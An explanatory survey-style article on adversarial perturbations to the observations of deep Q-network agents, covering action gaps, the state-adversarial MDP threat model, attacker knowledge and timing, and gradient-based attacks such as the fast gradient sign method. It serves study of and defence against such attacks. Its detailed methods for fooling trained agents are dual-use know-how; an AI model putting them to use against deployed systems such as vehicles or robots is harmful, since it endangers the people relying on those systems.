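# Adversarial attacks on the observations of Q-learning agents

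## How does a Q-learning agent choose an action, and what can a false observation change?

In an adversarial attack on observations, an attacker makes a small, deliberate change to what a trained AI system perceives, so that the system acts badly even though its surroundings have not changed. A Q-learning agent learns by trial and error to assign a number to every available action, then takes the action with the highest number. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) made such an agent miss the ball in the arcade game Pong with a change to the screen too faint to be preserved in an ordinary 8-bit image. They described their work as the first on such attacks against an already trained agent. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists altered observations among the most studied attacks in the field.

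### States, rewards and Q-values

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards. At each step of a task, the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a next state. The next state may depend partly on chance, but otherwise it depends only on the current state and the action. A task with this property is called a Markov decision process. In an Atari game, the actions are joystick moves and the reward is the change in score.

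The agent's goal is a high total reward over the whole game, with later rewards counting for less. The return from time $t$ is $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now adds about 0.37 to the current return.

The Q-value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. So $a$ itself may be a blunder, but the definition assumes perfect play after it. Q-values at one step are tied to those at the next:

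$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q^*(s_{\text{next}}, b)\right]$$

Q-learning turns this equation into a learning rule. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$, and after every step it moves that estimate part of the way towards what the step has just suggested. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, write the update with a step size $\alpha$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s_{\text{next}}, b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

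Suppose the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 6, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The target is then $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate rises from 5 to 5.14.

### From a table to a deep Q-network

The simplest form of Q-learning uses a table with a separate entry for every pair of state and action, which is infeasible when states are images. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes an image as input and outputs one Q-value for each action (the games had between 4 and 18 valid actions). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) treats this as a major step because the network went from raw pixels to joystick moves without hand-designed features. Tested on seven Atari games, DQN beat all earlier learning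 methods on six and a human expert on three.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its output and the Q-learning target. Two techniques keep training stable. Experience replay stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, so that the network does not learn from long runs of nearly identical frames. A target network, a copy of the Q-network updated only occasionally, supplies the values used to compute the target, so that the target does not shift every time the weights change.

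The standard input comes from an Atari screen, which is 210 by 160 pixels in colour. Mnih and colleagues converted the screen to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Huang and colleagues used the same 84 by 84 by 4 format, with brightness scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One observation is therefore a list of $84 \times 84 \times 4 = 28{,}224$ numbers between 0 and 1. The game's actual state is in the emulator's memory, which the agent never has access to. Work on attacks usually treats the unaltered stack of frames as the true state $s$.

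During training the agent sometimes acts at random in order to explore. A trained DQN, as Huang and colleagues set it up, simply takes the action with the highest Q-value:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

### When a false observation does harm

When an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the observation, the agent receives $s' = s + \delta$ while the true state remains $s$. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value at $s'$, but the environment still moves on from $s$, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) sets out. The perturbation therefore affects the game only through the agent's choice of action.

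A perturbation therefore does damage only if it changes which action has the highest Q-value. The table illustrates how much damage it can do, using invented Q-values for an agent with three actions. It covers the true state, where we assume the agent's Q-values are correct, and three perturbed observations of that state.

| Observation | Q(left) | Q(stay) | Q(right) | Action taken | Expected loss |
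|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 5.0 | 4.8 | 2.0 | left | 0 |
| Perturbation A | 7.1 | 6.0 | 1.5 | left | 0 |
| Perturbation B | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.1 | stay | 0.2 |
| Perturbation C | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 | right | 3.0 |

Perturbation A shifts one Q-value by 2.1 but does not reduce the value the agent receives. Perturbation B changes the Q-values only slightly, yet the agent loses 0.2 because the top two actions were nearly tied and the change reverses their order. Under perturbation C, the network outputs a Q-value of 9.0 for moving right, but that estimate applies to the false observation. In the true state, moving right is worth only 2.0, while the best action is worth 5.0.

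The quantity in the last column is the action gap, the Q-value of the preferred action minus that of another action in the same state:

$$\Delta(s,a) = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a)$$

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) uses "action gap" only for the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. Here it means the difference between the best action and any other, because an attack can aim at any action. This gap equals the loss from one wrong action followed by optimal play, since $Q^*(s,a)$ is by definition the return from taking $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The loss depends on the gap at the true state $s$, while the gap at the false observation $s'$ describes only how firmly the deceived network ranks its actions.

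A real network only estimates the gap, and its estimates have known problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN substantially overestimates its Q-values in some Atari games. The overestimation comes from the maximum in the update. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, if the estimates for several actions contain random errors, the highest estimate is likely to be one that is too high, and the update then passes that error back to earlier states. An error distorts the gap only if it differs between actions, because an error shared by every action in a state cancels out. If the network already ranks the actions wrongly, a perturbation could even make the agent choose a better one.

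Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1 during training, so a gap between Q-values in a network trained this way does not translate directly into game points.

Gaps in Atari games tend to be small. A frame lasts a sixtieth of a second and agents typically choose an action every four frames, so a single action has little effect on the game, as Bellemare and colleagues point out. Along one game of Space Invaders, they found that DQN's gaps were markedly smaller than those of agents trained with learning rules they had designed to widen the gaps. They were concerned that errors in learning can put the wrong action first when the gap is narrow, and a perturbation can do the same. Other things being equal, a narrow gap is easier for an attacker to overturn, but overturning it does the agent less harm.

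### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

The first evidence that a tiny change to a network's input can reorder its outputs came from image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took correctly classified pictures and searched for the smallest change to each that would produce a different label of their choosing. They called the results adversarial examples and found one for every picture they tried on every network they studied. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

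Random noise is far less harmful than changes chosen to cause errors. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two small networks from near-perfect to zero by changing images of handwritten digits by about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors in either network. The failure therefore depends heavily on the direction of the change as well as its size.

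*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the total. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output grows by $\varepsilon m n$. For an Atari observation and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, that is about 28 times the average weight magnitude. If the signs of the changes are random instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the output typically changes by only about 0.17 times the size of a typical weight. The argument is exact for linear models. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesized that it extends to deep networks, on the grounds that these behave nearly linearly over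 short distances. The success of attacks that are built on that assumption and need little compute supports this hypothesis.

A norm measures the size of a perturbation, and three norms are common. For example, an observation with two coordinates might have the perturbation $\delta = (0.3, -0.4)$.

- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance: $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate: 0.4.
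- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes: $0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7$.

The set of all observations within a given distance of $s$ is called a ball, whatever its shape. In two dimensions, the l2 ball is a disc, the l-infinity ball is a square and the l1 ball is a diamond. The budget is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. It is a radius $r$ in l2, or a limit $\varepsilon$ on each coordinate in l-infinity.

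The three norms are close together when there are two coordinates, but they can be far apart when there are 28,224. If every coordinate changes by $\varepsilon$, the l-infinity norm is $\varepsilon$, the l2 norm is $\varepsilon\sqrt{28{,}224} = 168\,\varepsilon$, and the l1 norm is $28{,}224\,\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues used this conversion to make attacks in the three norms comparable, so their l-infinity budget of 0.001 corresponds to an l2 budget of 0.168. An attacker with that l2 budget can change every pixel by 0.001 or a single pixel by 0.168, whereas the l-infinity budget lets no pixel change by more than 0.001. A budget therefore means little without its norm, and two papers that both report "0.1" may be describing attacks of very different strength.

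### Where an agent differs from a classifier

The usual score for a classifier counts every wrong label equally, but an agent's wrong actions can lose different amounts of reward. In the table above, "stay" and "right" are both wrong, and one loses fifteen times as much as the other. An attack that changes the agent's action in nine frames out of ten may do little harm if the gaps between action values in those frames are tiny, so the share of changed actions is a poor guide to lost reward.

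The other difference is that an agent's action helps determine which state comes next, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next picture it receives. Perturbations therefore compound over the course of a game, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Bellemare and colleagues devised a small example for another purpose that also lets us calculate how much a false observation can harm an agent. The agent has an endless supply of cake and chooses at each step whether to eat. Abstaining gives no reward. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a one-in-two chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently. They set the value of the bad state so that abstaining is better by a small gap $g$. An attacker who tricks the agent into eating once reduces the agent's expected return by $g$. Doing so at every opportunity reduces it by $g/(1 - \gamma/2)$,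 which is about $1.8g$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

The same bookkeeping works in any Markov decision process. Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest Q-value in state $s$, which is the expected return under perfect play. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) defines the suboptimality gap of an action as $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, and the total expected loss of an agent under attack is the discounted sum of these gaps over the true states it passes through:

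$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right)\right]$$

The actions $a_t$ and states $s_t$ in this sum depend on what the attacker did earlier. A perturbation that causes the agent almost no loss at the current step can still be worth making if it leads the agent to a state where the gaps are large and the attacker can perturb the observation again.

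## What is the attacker assumed to control, know and want?

A threat model lists the assumptions about an attacker's powers, knowledge and aims. In attacks on a DQN's observations, the attacker sees the true state $s_t$ at every step $t$ and gives the agent a perturbed observation $s'_t$ within the budget. The agent chooses its action based on $s'_t$, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state $s_t$ and that action.

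The attacker can change the image the agent receives, but cannot directly change the agent's actions, its reward or the game itself. Papers that share these assumptions still differ considerably in what else they allow the attacker, and readers can't tell which version a paper used from the size of the perturbation budget alone.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* turned this sequence into a formal problem, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). To the states $S$, actions $A$, reward function $R$, transition probabilities $p$ and discount factor $\gamma$ of an ordinary Markov decision process, the SA-MDP adds one element, $B$:

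$$(S, A, B, R, p, \gamma)$$

For every state $s$, the perturbation set $B(s)$ contains the observations that the attacker may show in its place. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that maps each state to an observation, with $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. With an l2 budget of $r$, the set is

$$B(s) = \{s' : \|s' - s\|_2 \le r\}$$

Without such a limit, the attacker could pass off any state as any other, and the problem can become trivial. $B(s)$ is meant to contain neighbours of $s$, such as readings within a sensor's known error, so that even an inaccurate observation stays meaningful. The paper's experiments all used l-infinity balls. For DQN agents playing Atari games, the budget was 1/255, which is one grey level in an 8-bit image.

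The formal analysis also assumes that the attacker is Markovian (it looks only at the current state), stationary (its rule never changes) and deterministic (it doesn't randomize). Many common attacks fit this description, because they compute the perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed weights. Ruling out randomness doesn't weaken the attacker, since the paper proves that the strongest attacker is deterministic.

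Once we fix both the agent and the attacker, they act together like a single policy, and we can write down its value. Let $a = \arg\max_b Q(\nu(s), b)$ be the action that the deceived agent takes. Then

$$\tilde V(s) = \sum_{s_{\text{next}}} p(s_{\text{next}} \mid s, a)\left[R(s, a, s_{\text{next}}) + \gamma \tilde V(s_{\text{next}})\right]$$

The false observation $\nu(s)$ appears only in the choice of $a$.

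The formal definition, in which $\nu$ replaces a state with another state, fits pixel games less well. Sun and Zheng (2024) point out in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that adding noise to pixels mostly produces screens that could never occur in the game.

### How the SA-MDP differs from its neighbours

Reinforcement learning already had several ways to describe an agent that faces uncertainty or an opponent. The table compares them with the SA-MDP.

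| Problem | Source of the trouble | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observable MDP | Chance generates observations by a fixed rule | An incomplete or noisy observation |
| Robust MDP | The worst transition probabilities from an allowed set | The true state |
| Two-player Markov game | An opponent whose actions help determine the next state | The true state |
| SA-MDP | The worst observation from $B(s)$ | A false observation |

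The partially observable problem looks closest. The definition in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* includes a probability distribution over observations, which the agent can use to infer the state it is probably in. Any one attacker fits this definition, as a distribution that puts all its weight on $\nu(s)$. But the worst-case attacker picks $\nu$ in response to the agent's policy, so changing the policy can change $\nu$. An agent under attack also doesn't know $\nu$, as Sun and Zheng note.

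A robust MDP suits a robot whose parts are heavier or longer than in the simulator. The robot observes its situation correctly, but its actions have unexpected effects.

In a two-player game, the opponent can harm the agent by making legal moves. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that trained an opponent to behave in ways that confuse the agent. Such an opponent changes the state of the game, which the agent still observes correctly, whereas an SA-MDP attacker changes only what the agent observes.

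Sun and Zheng treat the SA-MDP as a game in which only the attacker sees the true state. The agent commits to a policy, and the attacker studies it and chooses the most damaging response. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the false observations.

### When the attacker strikes, and how much it may spend

An attacker can perturb the agent's observations during or after training. After training, the weights no longer change, so the agent acts normally again once the perturbations stop. During training, the agent stores the false observations and learns from them, so the damage can outlast the attack.

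*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes a training-time attack on DQNs. The attacker first trains its own network on a reward it chooses, to produce the policy it wants the agent to learn. It then perturbs each next state so that the agent's target network ranks the attacker's preferred action highest. The agent computes its learning target from the perturbed state, so its Q-values gradually shift towards the attacker's policy.

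DQN agents can adapt to some interference. In a follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017), the same two researchers perturbed each training observation with a fixed probability, changing each pixel by at most 0.004 (an l-infinity budget). On Breakout and Pong, agents got worse for a while and then recovered when 20% or 40% of observations were perturbed. At 80% and 100%, they did not recover before the experiment ended. The researchers suggest that recovery begins once the agent's replay memory holds enough perturbed steps. That may explain the delay, but not why agents failed to recover at 100%, where the memory fills with perturbed steps fastest.

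Test-time attackers may act at every step or only at some. The SA-MDP covers both cases, since the attacker can skip a step by setting $\nu(s) = s$, but it doesn't limit the number of steps attacked. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) restricts the attack to selected frames, on the grounds that the attacker may have limited communication with the agent's system, that fewer interventions are harder to detect, and that many frames hardly affect the score.

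The budget itself can apply to each step or to the whole episode. In the SA-MDP the attacker gets a fresh allowance in every state. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the attacker a single l2 budget $B$ (a number here, not the set above) for everything it does:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$$

An attacker who spreads an episode budget of $B$ evenly over $T$ steps can use $B/\sqrt{T}$ on each. With $B = 1$ and an episode of 1,000 steps, that is about 0.03 per step, though the attacker could also use the whole budget on a single step. Conversely, a budget of 1 at every step adds up to about 32 over the same episode. We can't convert between the two kinds of budget without knowing the episode's length.

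The episode budget lets the attacker concentrate its perturbations on important moments, such as when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle. It also violates the SA-MDP's assumptions, because the best perturbation now depends on the remaining budget as well as the current state. Kumar and colleagues allow for this by letting the attacker use the full history of states, observations and actions, partly because a real attacker could work out the agent's defence by watching it.

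### What counts as one observation

A standard DQN takes a stack of the last four frames as input, so each frame is part of the input for four consecutive decisions. Many attacks nevertheless compute a new perturbation for the entire stack at every step. Tekgul and colleagues point out that this requires the attacker to rewrite frames the agent has already stored. They consider this assumption too strong, because an attacker who can write to the agent's memory could put anything there and would not need subtle perturbations.

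The stricter rule, which *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adopts from earlier work, lets the attacker alter each frame only once, when it first arrives. The attacker can therefore change only 7,056 of the 28,224 numbers in the current observation. The other three quarters keep the perturbations it chose earlier, before it knew exactly what the current state would be.

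The rule also affects how much of an episode budget a change uses. If the attacker makes a change of l2 size $d$ to one frame, it uses $d$ when we measure frames but $2d$ when we measure stacks. This is because the same change appears in four stacks, which gives $\sqrt{4d^2} = 2d$.

None of this arises for the SA-MDP paper's Atari agents, which take a single frame as input, according to Tekgul and colleagues. But using a single frame makes the attacker's budget harder to compare with others. The largest perturbation in an l-infinity ball of radius 1/255 has an l2 norm of 0.33 for one 84 by 84 frame and 0.66 for a stack of four.

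The valid range of pixel values also limits the attacker, who can't make a black pixel any darker. If the attack clips $s + \delta$ to this range, the attacker can produce only observations that lie in both the ball and the range. Without clipping, the network may receive values that no image could contain.

An 8-bit image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004, so rounding to the nearest level erases any change smaller than about 0.002, including the perturbations of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used. To make changes that small, an attacker has to alter the image within the software, after the software converts it to decimal numbers and before the network reads them.

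### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the network's weights, so it can use gradients to compute how a small change in each pixel affects each Q-value. This is enough if the attacker only wants to change the current action. Behzadan and Munir note that such an attacker doesn't need to know the reward function or the environment's dynamics. Sun and Zheng assume an attacker that knows more, including the agent's policy and the whole MDP, so it can work out where a wrong action will lead. The attacker in *On the Perturbed States for Transformed Input-robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) can see states, actions and rewards but doesn't know the environment's dynamics.

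The term "black-box" covers several different situations. Huang and colleagues studied two kinds of attacker who have access to the training environment, such as the game simulator, but not to the agent's network. The first knows the network's architecture and the training algorithm, and lacks only the random starting weights. The second doesn't know the training algorithm either. Both train a substitute network, compute perturbations on it, and rely on those perturbations also working against the real agent.

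An attacker with no substitute model may still be able to query the agent by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes attacks that use queries to estimate gradients by finite differences, which means repeatedly changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. Changing one coordinate at a time takes more than 28,000 queries for a single Atari observation. The attacker also needs numerical outputs, not just the chosen action, because a tiny change to one pixel rarely alters that action. The paper's query attacks reduce the number of queries by estimating gradients only on an episode's early frames and then reusing one perturbation on later frames.

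An attacker needs the least access when it works from recorded behaviour. In the training-time attack described above, the attacker watches the agent's states, actions and rewards and trains a replica on them. Although this attacker has never seen inside the system, Behzadan and Munir assume that it knows a fair amount: the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the agent updates its target network. If the reward function is secret, they suggest estimating it from the agent's behaviour. The attacker can also guess the architecture, because an agent that takes images as input probably uses a convolutional network.

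### What the attacker wants

The attacker's simplest goal, in an untargeted attack, is to make the agent take any action other than the one it would have taken. Many papers use this goal as a proxy for the more ambitious goal of a low total reward, although wrong actions reduce the reward only slightly where the action gaps are small.

An attacker may instead want the agent to behave in a particular way. In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018), the attacker can choose any reward function. It trains a second neural network to perturb the inputs of a trained DQN so that the DQN's actions earn the attacker's reward. The DQN's weights stay fixed. An agent attacked this way might keep a reasonable score while doing something its owner never intended.

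*Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (2022) assumes that encounters with attackers are exceedingly rare. It therefore considers whether an attack can push the agent into an unsafe state, rather than how much average reward the agent would lose. This seems the more natural measure for a car or a surgical robot. In games there is little difference between the two measures, which may be one reason why papers on Atari report scores.

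Most attackers also want to avoid detection. Tekgul and colleagues require a successful attack to go undetected, leave the agent with a low return, and run fast enough for real time.

### Who could do this, and in time?

Behzadan and Munir describe the attacker as a man in the middle who sits between the environment and the agent and alters the state before the agent observes it. They suggest that the attacker could alter the state in time by predicting future states, acting faster than the agent samples its input, or delaying the observation. Their 2018 paper, *Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise*, makes the same assumption. Sun and Zheng name faulty sensors and communication channels as possible entry points for the attacker.

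Attacks through the physical world fit the model less well. Behzadan and Munir propose rearranging objects or lighting up certain areas with a laser pointer, but moving an object changes the true state, which the SA-MDP rules out. An attacker using lights and objects is also unlikely to be able to set 28,224 numbers separately, several times a second. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) notes that applying an attack at every time step in the physical world remains difficult.

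Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Tekgul and colleagues calculated that an attacker facing a DQN in Pong has about 16 milliseconds per frame, after subtracting the agent's own response time. On their hardware, an attack with a single gradient step took 1.3 milliseconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of steps, a ten-step attack would just fit and a 50-step attack would not. The attacker had more time in Behzadan and Munir's first experiment, because the agent sampled the screen only eight times a second.

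Tekgul and colleagues also removed several of the less realistic assumptions. Their attacker can't reset the game, try out several perturbations on the agent, or rewrite stored frames. It uses a single recorded episode and a copy of the agent's network, including the weights, to compute one fixed pattern in advance. It then adds that pattern to every incoming frame, which takes 0.027 milliseconds per frame. At an l-infinity budget of 0.01, this lowered a DQN agent's average Pong score from 21 to −19.8, where −21 is the worst possible.

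Newer work still gives the attacker tight time limits but detailed knowledge of the agent. *CIVA* (2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. The attacker can use only current and past images and has time for only a few gradient steps per frame, but it has full access to the network's policy and value outputs and their gradients.

An attacker who controls the channel could freeze the picture or replay an old one instead of making small perturbations. Tekgul and colleagues exclude such attacks because they are easy to detect. Limiting the attacker to a small perturbation budget therefore assumes that a person or a program checks the incoming images and would notice a larger change. If nobody is checking, the attacker has no reason to stay within the budget. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026)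 models the check explicitly. The attacker first eavesdrops to learn how the system behaves, then feeds the agent falsified states, while the agent looks for signs of a breach.

Some researchers say the attacker need not be real. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* uses the attacker partly to describe worst-case measurement error, such as a slightly wrong GPS position that makes a car hit a wall. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) likewise lists sensor noise and measurement errors alongside man-in-the-middle attacks. If no perturbation in $B(s)$ can harm the agent, no sensor error in $B(s)$ can either.

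This argument is sound for guarantees, but a successful attack shows only that a harmful perturbation exists. It gives little evidence of how often ordinary noise would produce one. In the Atari experiments of Tekgul and colleagues, random noise within the same l-infinity budgets caused no significant drop in score.

A guarantee covers only errors inside the ball, and in l2 these can be very faint. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each of 28,224 coordinates has a typical l2 norm of $168\,\sigma$, so a ball of radius 0.168 covers such noise only up to a $\sigma$ of about 0.001, or a quarter of a grey level.

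## How is a perturbation inside an l2 ball computed?

An attacker computes the perturbation with gradients, because the ball contains too many observations to try them all. It has one dimension for each number in the observation (28,224 for a standard Atari input). The software that computes how the network's output changes with its weights during training can also compute how the output changes with each pixel. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the observation.

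Some methods fix the budget and search within it for the observation that most undermines the agent's preferred action. Others search for the smallest perturbation that changes the action, and the attacker then checks whether it fits the budget. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods for image classifiers and later applied them to Q-learning agents.

### One gradient step

The attacker first chooses a loss $J$, a function of the observation that rises as the agent's preferred action $a^*$ loses ground to the others. Close to $s$, a linear approximation describes how $J$ changes:

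$$J(s+\delta) \approx J(s) + g\cdot\delta, \qquad g = \nabla J(s)$$

Only the dot product $g \cdot \delta$ depends on the perturbation. It equals $\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If $\delta$ can have length at most $r$, the dot product is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as the gradient and uses the whole budget:

$$\delta = r\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

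According to the approximation, this step raises the loss by $r\|g\|_2$.

An l-infinity budget leads to a different step, because each coordinate can move by up to $\varepsilon$ whatever the others do. The best step is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues worked out for a linear model, with the gradient in place of the weights:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$$

The fast gradient sign method, which "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced for image classifiers, takes the step $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ and raises the approximate loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. It changes pixels that barely affect the loss as much as the most important one, while the l2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient.

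Huang and colleagues applied both steps to game-playing agents. They also used an l1 version, which concentrates the perturbation on the pixels with the largest gradients. Against a DQN playing Pong, the l1 perturbation added a fake ball below the real one.

Some later papers use a single formula for every norm. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, writes the step as $\varepsilon$ times the gradient divided by its $p$-norm. This step stays within the budget for any $p$, but it is the best step only for $p = 2$. For $p = \infty$, it changes only the pixels with the largest gradient by the full $\varepsilon$ and changes the others by less, although the budget allows a change of $\varepsilon$ in every pixel.

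The derivation also covers an attacker who can alter only the newest frame in a stack of four. The attacker sets the gradient entries for the three older frames to zero before dividing by the norm. If the gradient was spread evenly over the four frames, the remaining gradient has half the norm, so the same $r$ raises the loss by half as much.

### An example with two actions

Suppose an observation consists of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the agent has two actions with the following Q-values:

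$$Q(a_1) = 0.3x + 0.4y, \qquad Q(a_2) = 0.30$$

At the true state $s = (0.5, 0.5)$, $Q(a_1)$ is 0.35, so the agent takes $a_1$ and the action gap is 0.05. The attacker wants to reduce this gap, so the loss is the negative of the gap.

The gradient of the gap is $(0.3, 0.4)$, and its norm is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$. A step of length $t$ straight against this gradient reduces the gap by $0.5t$. The gap therefore reaches zero at a distance of

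$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{gradient norm}} = \frac{0.05}{0.5} = 0.1$$

With a budget of $r = 0.12$, the attacker can go slightly past that point. The unit vector opposite the gradient is $(-0.6, -0.8)$, so the perturbation is $(-0.072, -0.096)$ and the perturbed observation is $(0.428, 0.404)$. $Q(a_1)$ is then $0.1284 + 0.1616 = 0.29$, so the agent switches to $a_2$. With a budget of 0.09, no perturbation would make the agent switch.

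The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary between the two actions depends on the norm.

| Norm | Perturbation that reaches the boundary | Size in that norm |
|---|---|---|
| l2 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.1 |
| l-infinity | (−0.071, −0.071) | 0.071 |
| l1 | (0, −0.125) | 0.125 |

In this example, a random step of length 0.12 would change the action about one time in five, because it has to point within 34 degrees of the best direction. A random step is far less likely to change an Atari agent's action, because it typically changes the loss by only about 1/168 as much as the best step of the same length.

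### Why attackers pass Q-values through a softmax

An attack on an image classifier usually raises the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. This loss is hard to apply to a DQN because the frames have no labels for the correct joystick move and the network outputs Q-values rather than probabilities.

Huang and colleagues dealt with the first difficulty by assuming that the agent plays well, so its own choice $a^*$ can serve as the correct label. The second difficulty arises because a trained DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value. As a policy, it assigns that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. A tiny change to the observation doesn't change these probabilities unless the observation lies on the boundary between two actions. The gradient of the loss is therefore zero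 almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to perturb the observation.

Their solution was to convert the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi(a \mid s') = \frac{e^{Q(s',a)/T}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)/T}}$$

The temperature $T$, which they set to 1, controls how much of the probability goes to the action with the highest Q-value. The attacker uses these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still takes the action with the highest Q-value. In the two-action example, the softmax probability of $a_1$ is 0.512 at the true state and 0.498 at the perturbed observation. This probability changes smoothly with the observation, so it has a gradient.

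Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, relates this loss to the Q-values themselves. Substituting the softmax into the cross-entropy gives

$$J(s') = \log\sum_b e^{Q(s',b)/T} - \frac{Q(s',a^*)}{T} \approx \frac{\max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s',a^*)}{T}$$

The approximation improves as $T$ decreases. Raising the cross-entropy therefore roughly amounts to increasing the lead of some other action over $a^*$ at the false observation. A large lead there doesn't imply a large loss of reward.

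Differentiating the exact loss shows which direction the attack takes:

$$\nabla J(s') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{b \ne a^*} \pi(b \mid s')\left[\nabla Q(s',b) - \nabla Q(s',a^*)\right]$$

Each term in square brackets is the direction that most quickly favours action $b$ over $a^*$. The gradient adds these directions, weighted by the softmax probabilities. With two actions there is only one such direction, so the softmax loss and the action gap lead to the same step. With 18 nearly tied actions, the gradient blends 17 directions and may not point towards the nearest boundary.

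A lower temperature puts more of the weight on the runner-up, but it also shrinks the gradient. Dividing by the norm corrects for the shrinkage only while the computer can represent the numbers. If the gap between $a^*$ and the runner-up exceeds about $17T$, standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of $a^*$ to exactly 1. If the gap exceeds about $104T$, it also rounds the other probabilities to 0, which leaves no gradient.

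This is unlikely to be a problem for an attacker using $T = 1$ in Atari games, where training usually clips rewards to between −1 and 1 and action gaps tend to be small. It could matter in other tasks. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 also multiplies the action gaps by 1,000 without changing which actions are best, and the same attack might then fail for purely numerical reasons.

### Many small steps

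The one-step attack relies on the linear approximation all the way to the edge of the ball. An attacker can instead take a short step, recompute the gradient at the new point and repeat. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio did this on images in 2016, using the sign of the gradient for each step. Most papers now call the method projected gradient descent (PGD) and cite Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The word "descent" is slightly misleading here because the attacker is increasing a loss.

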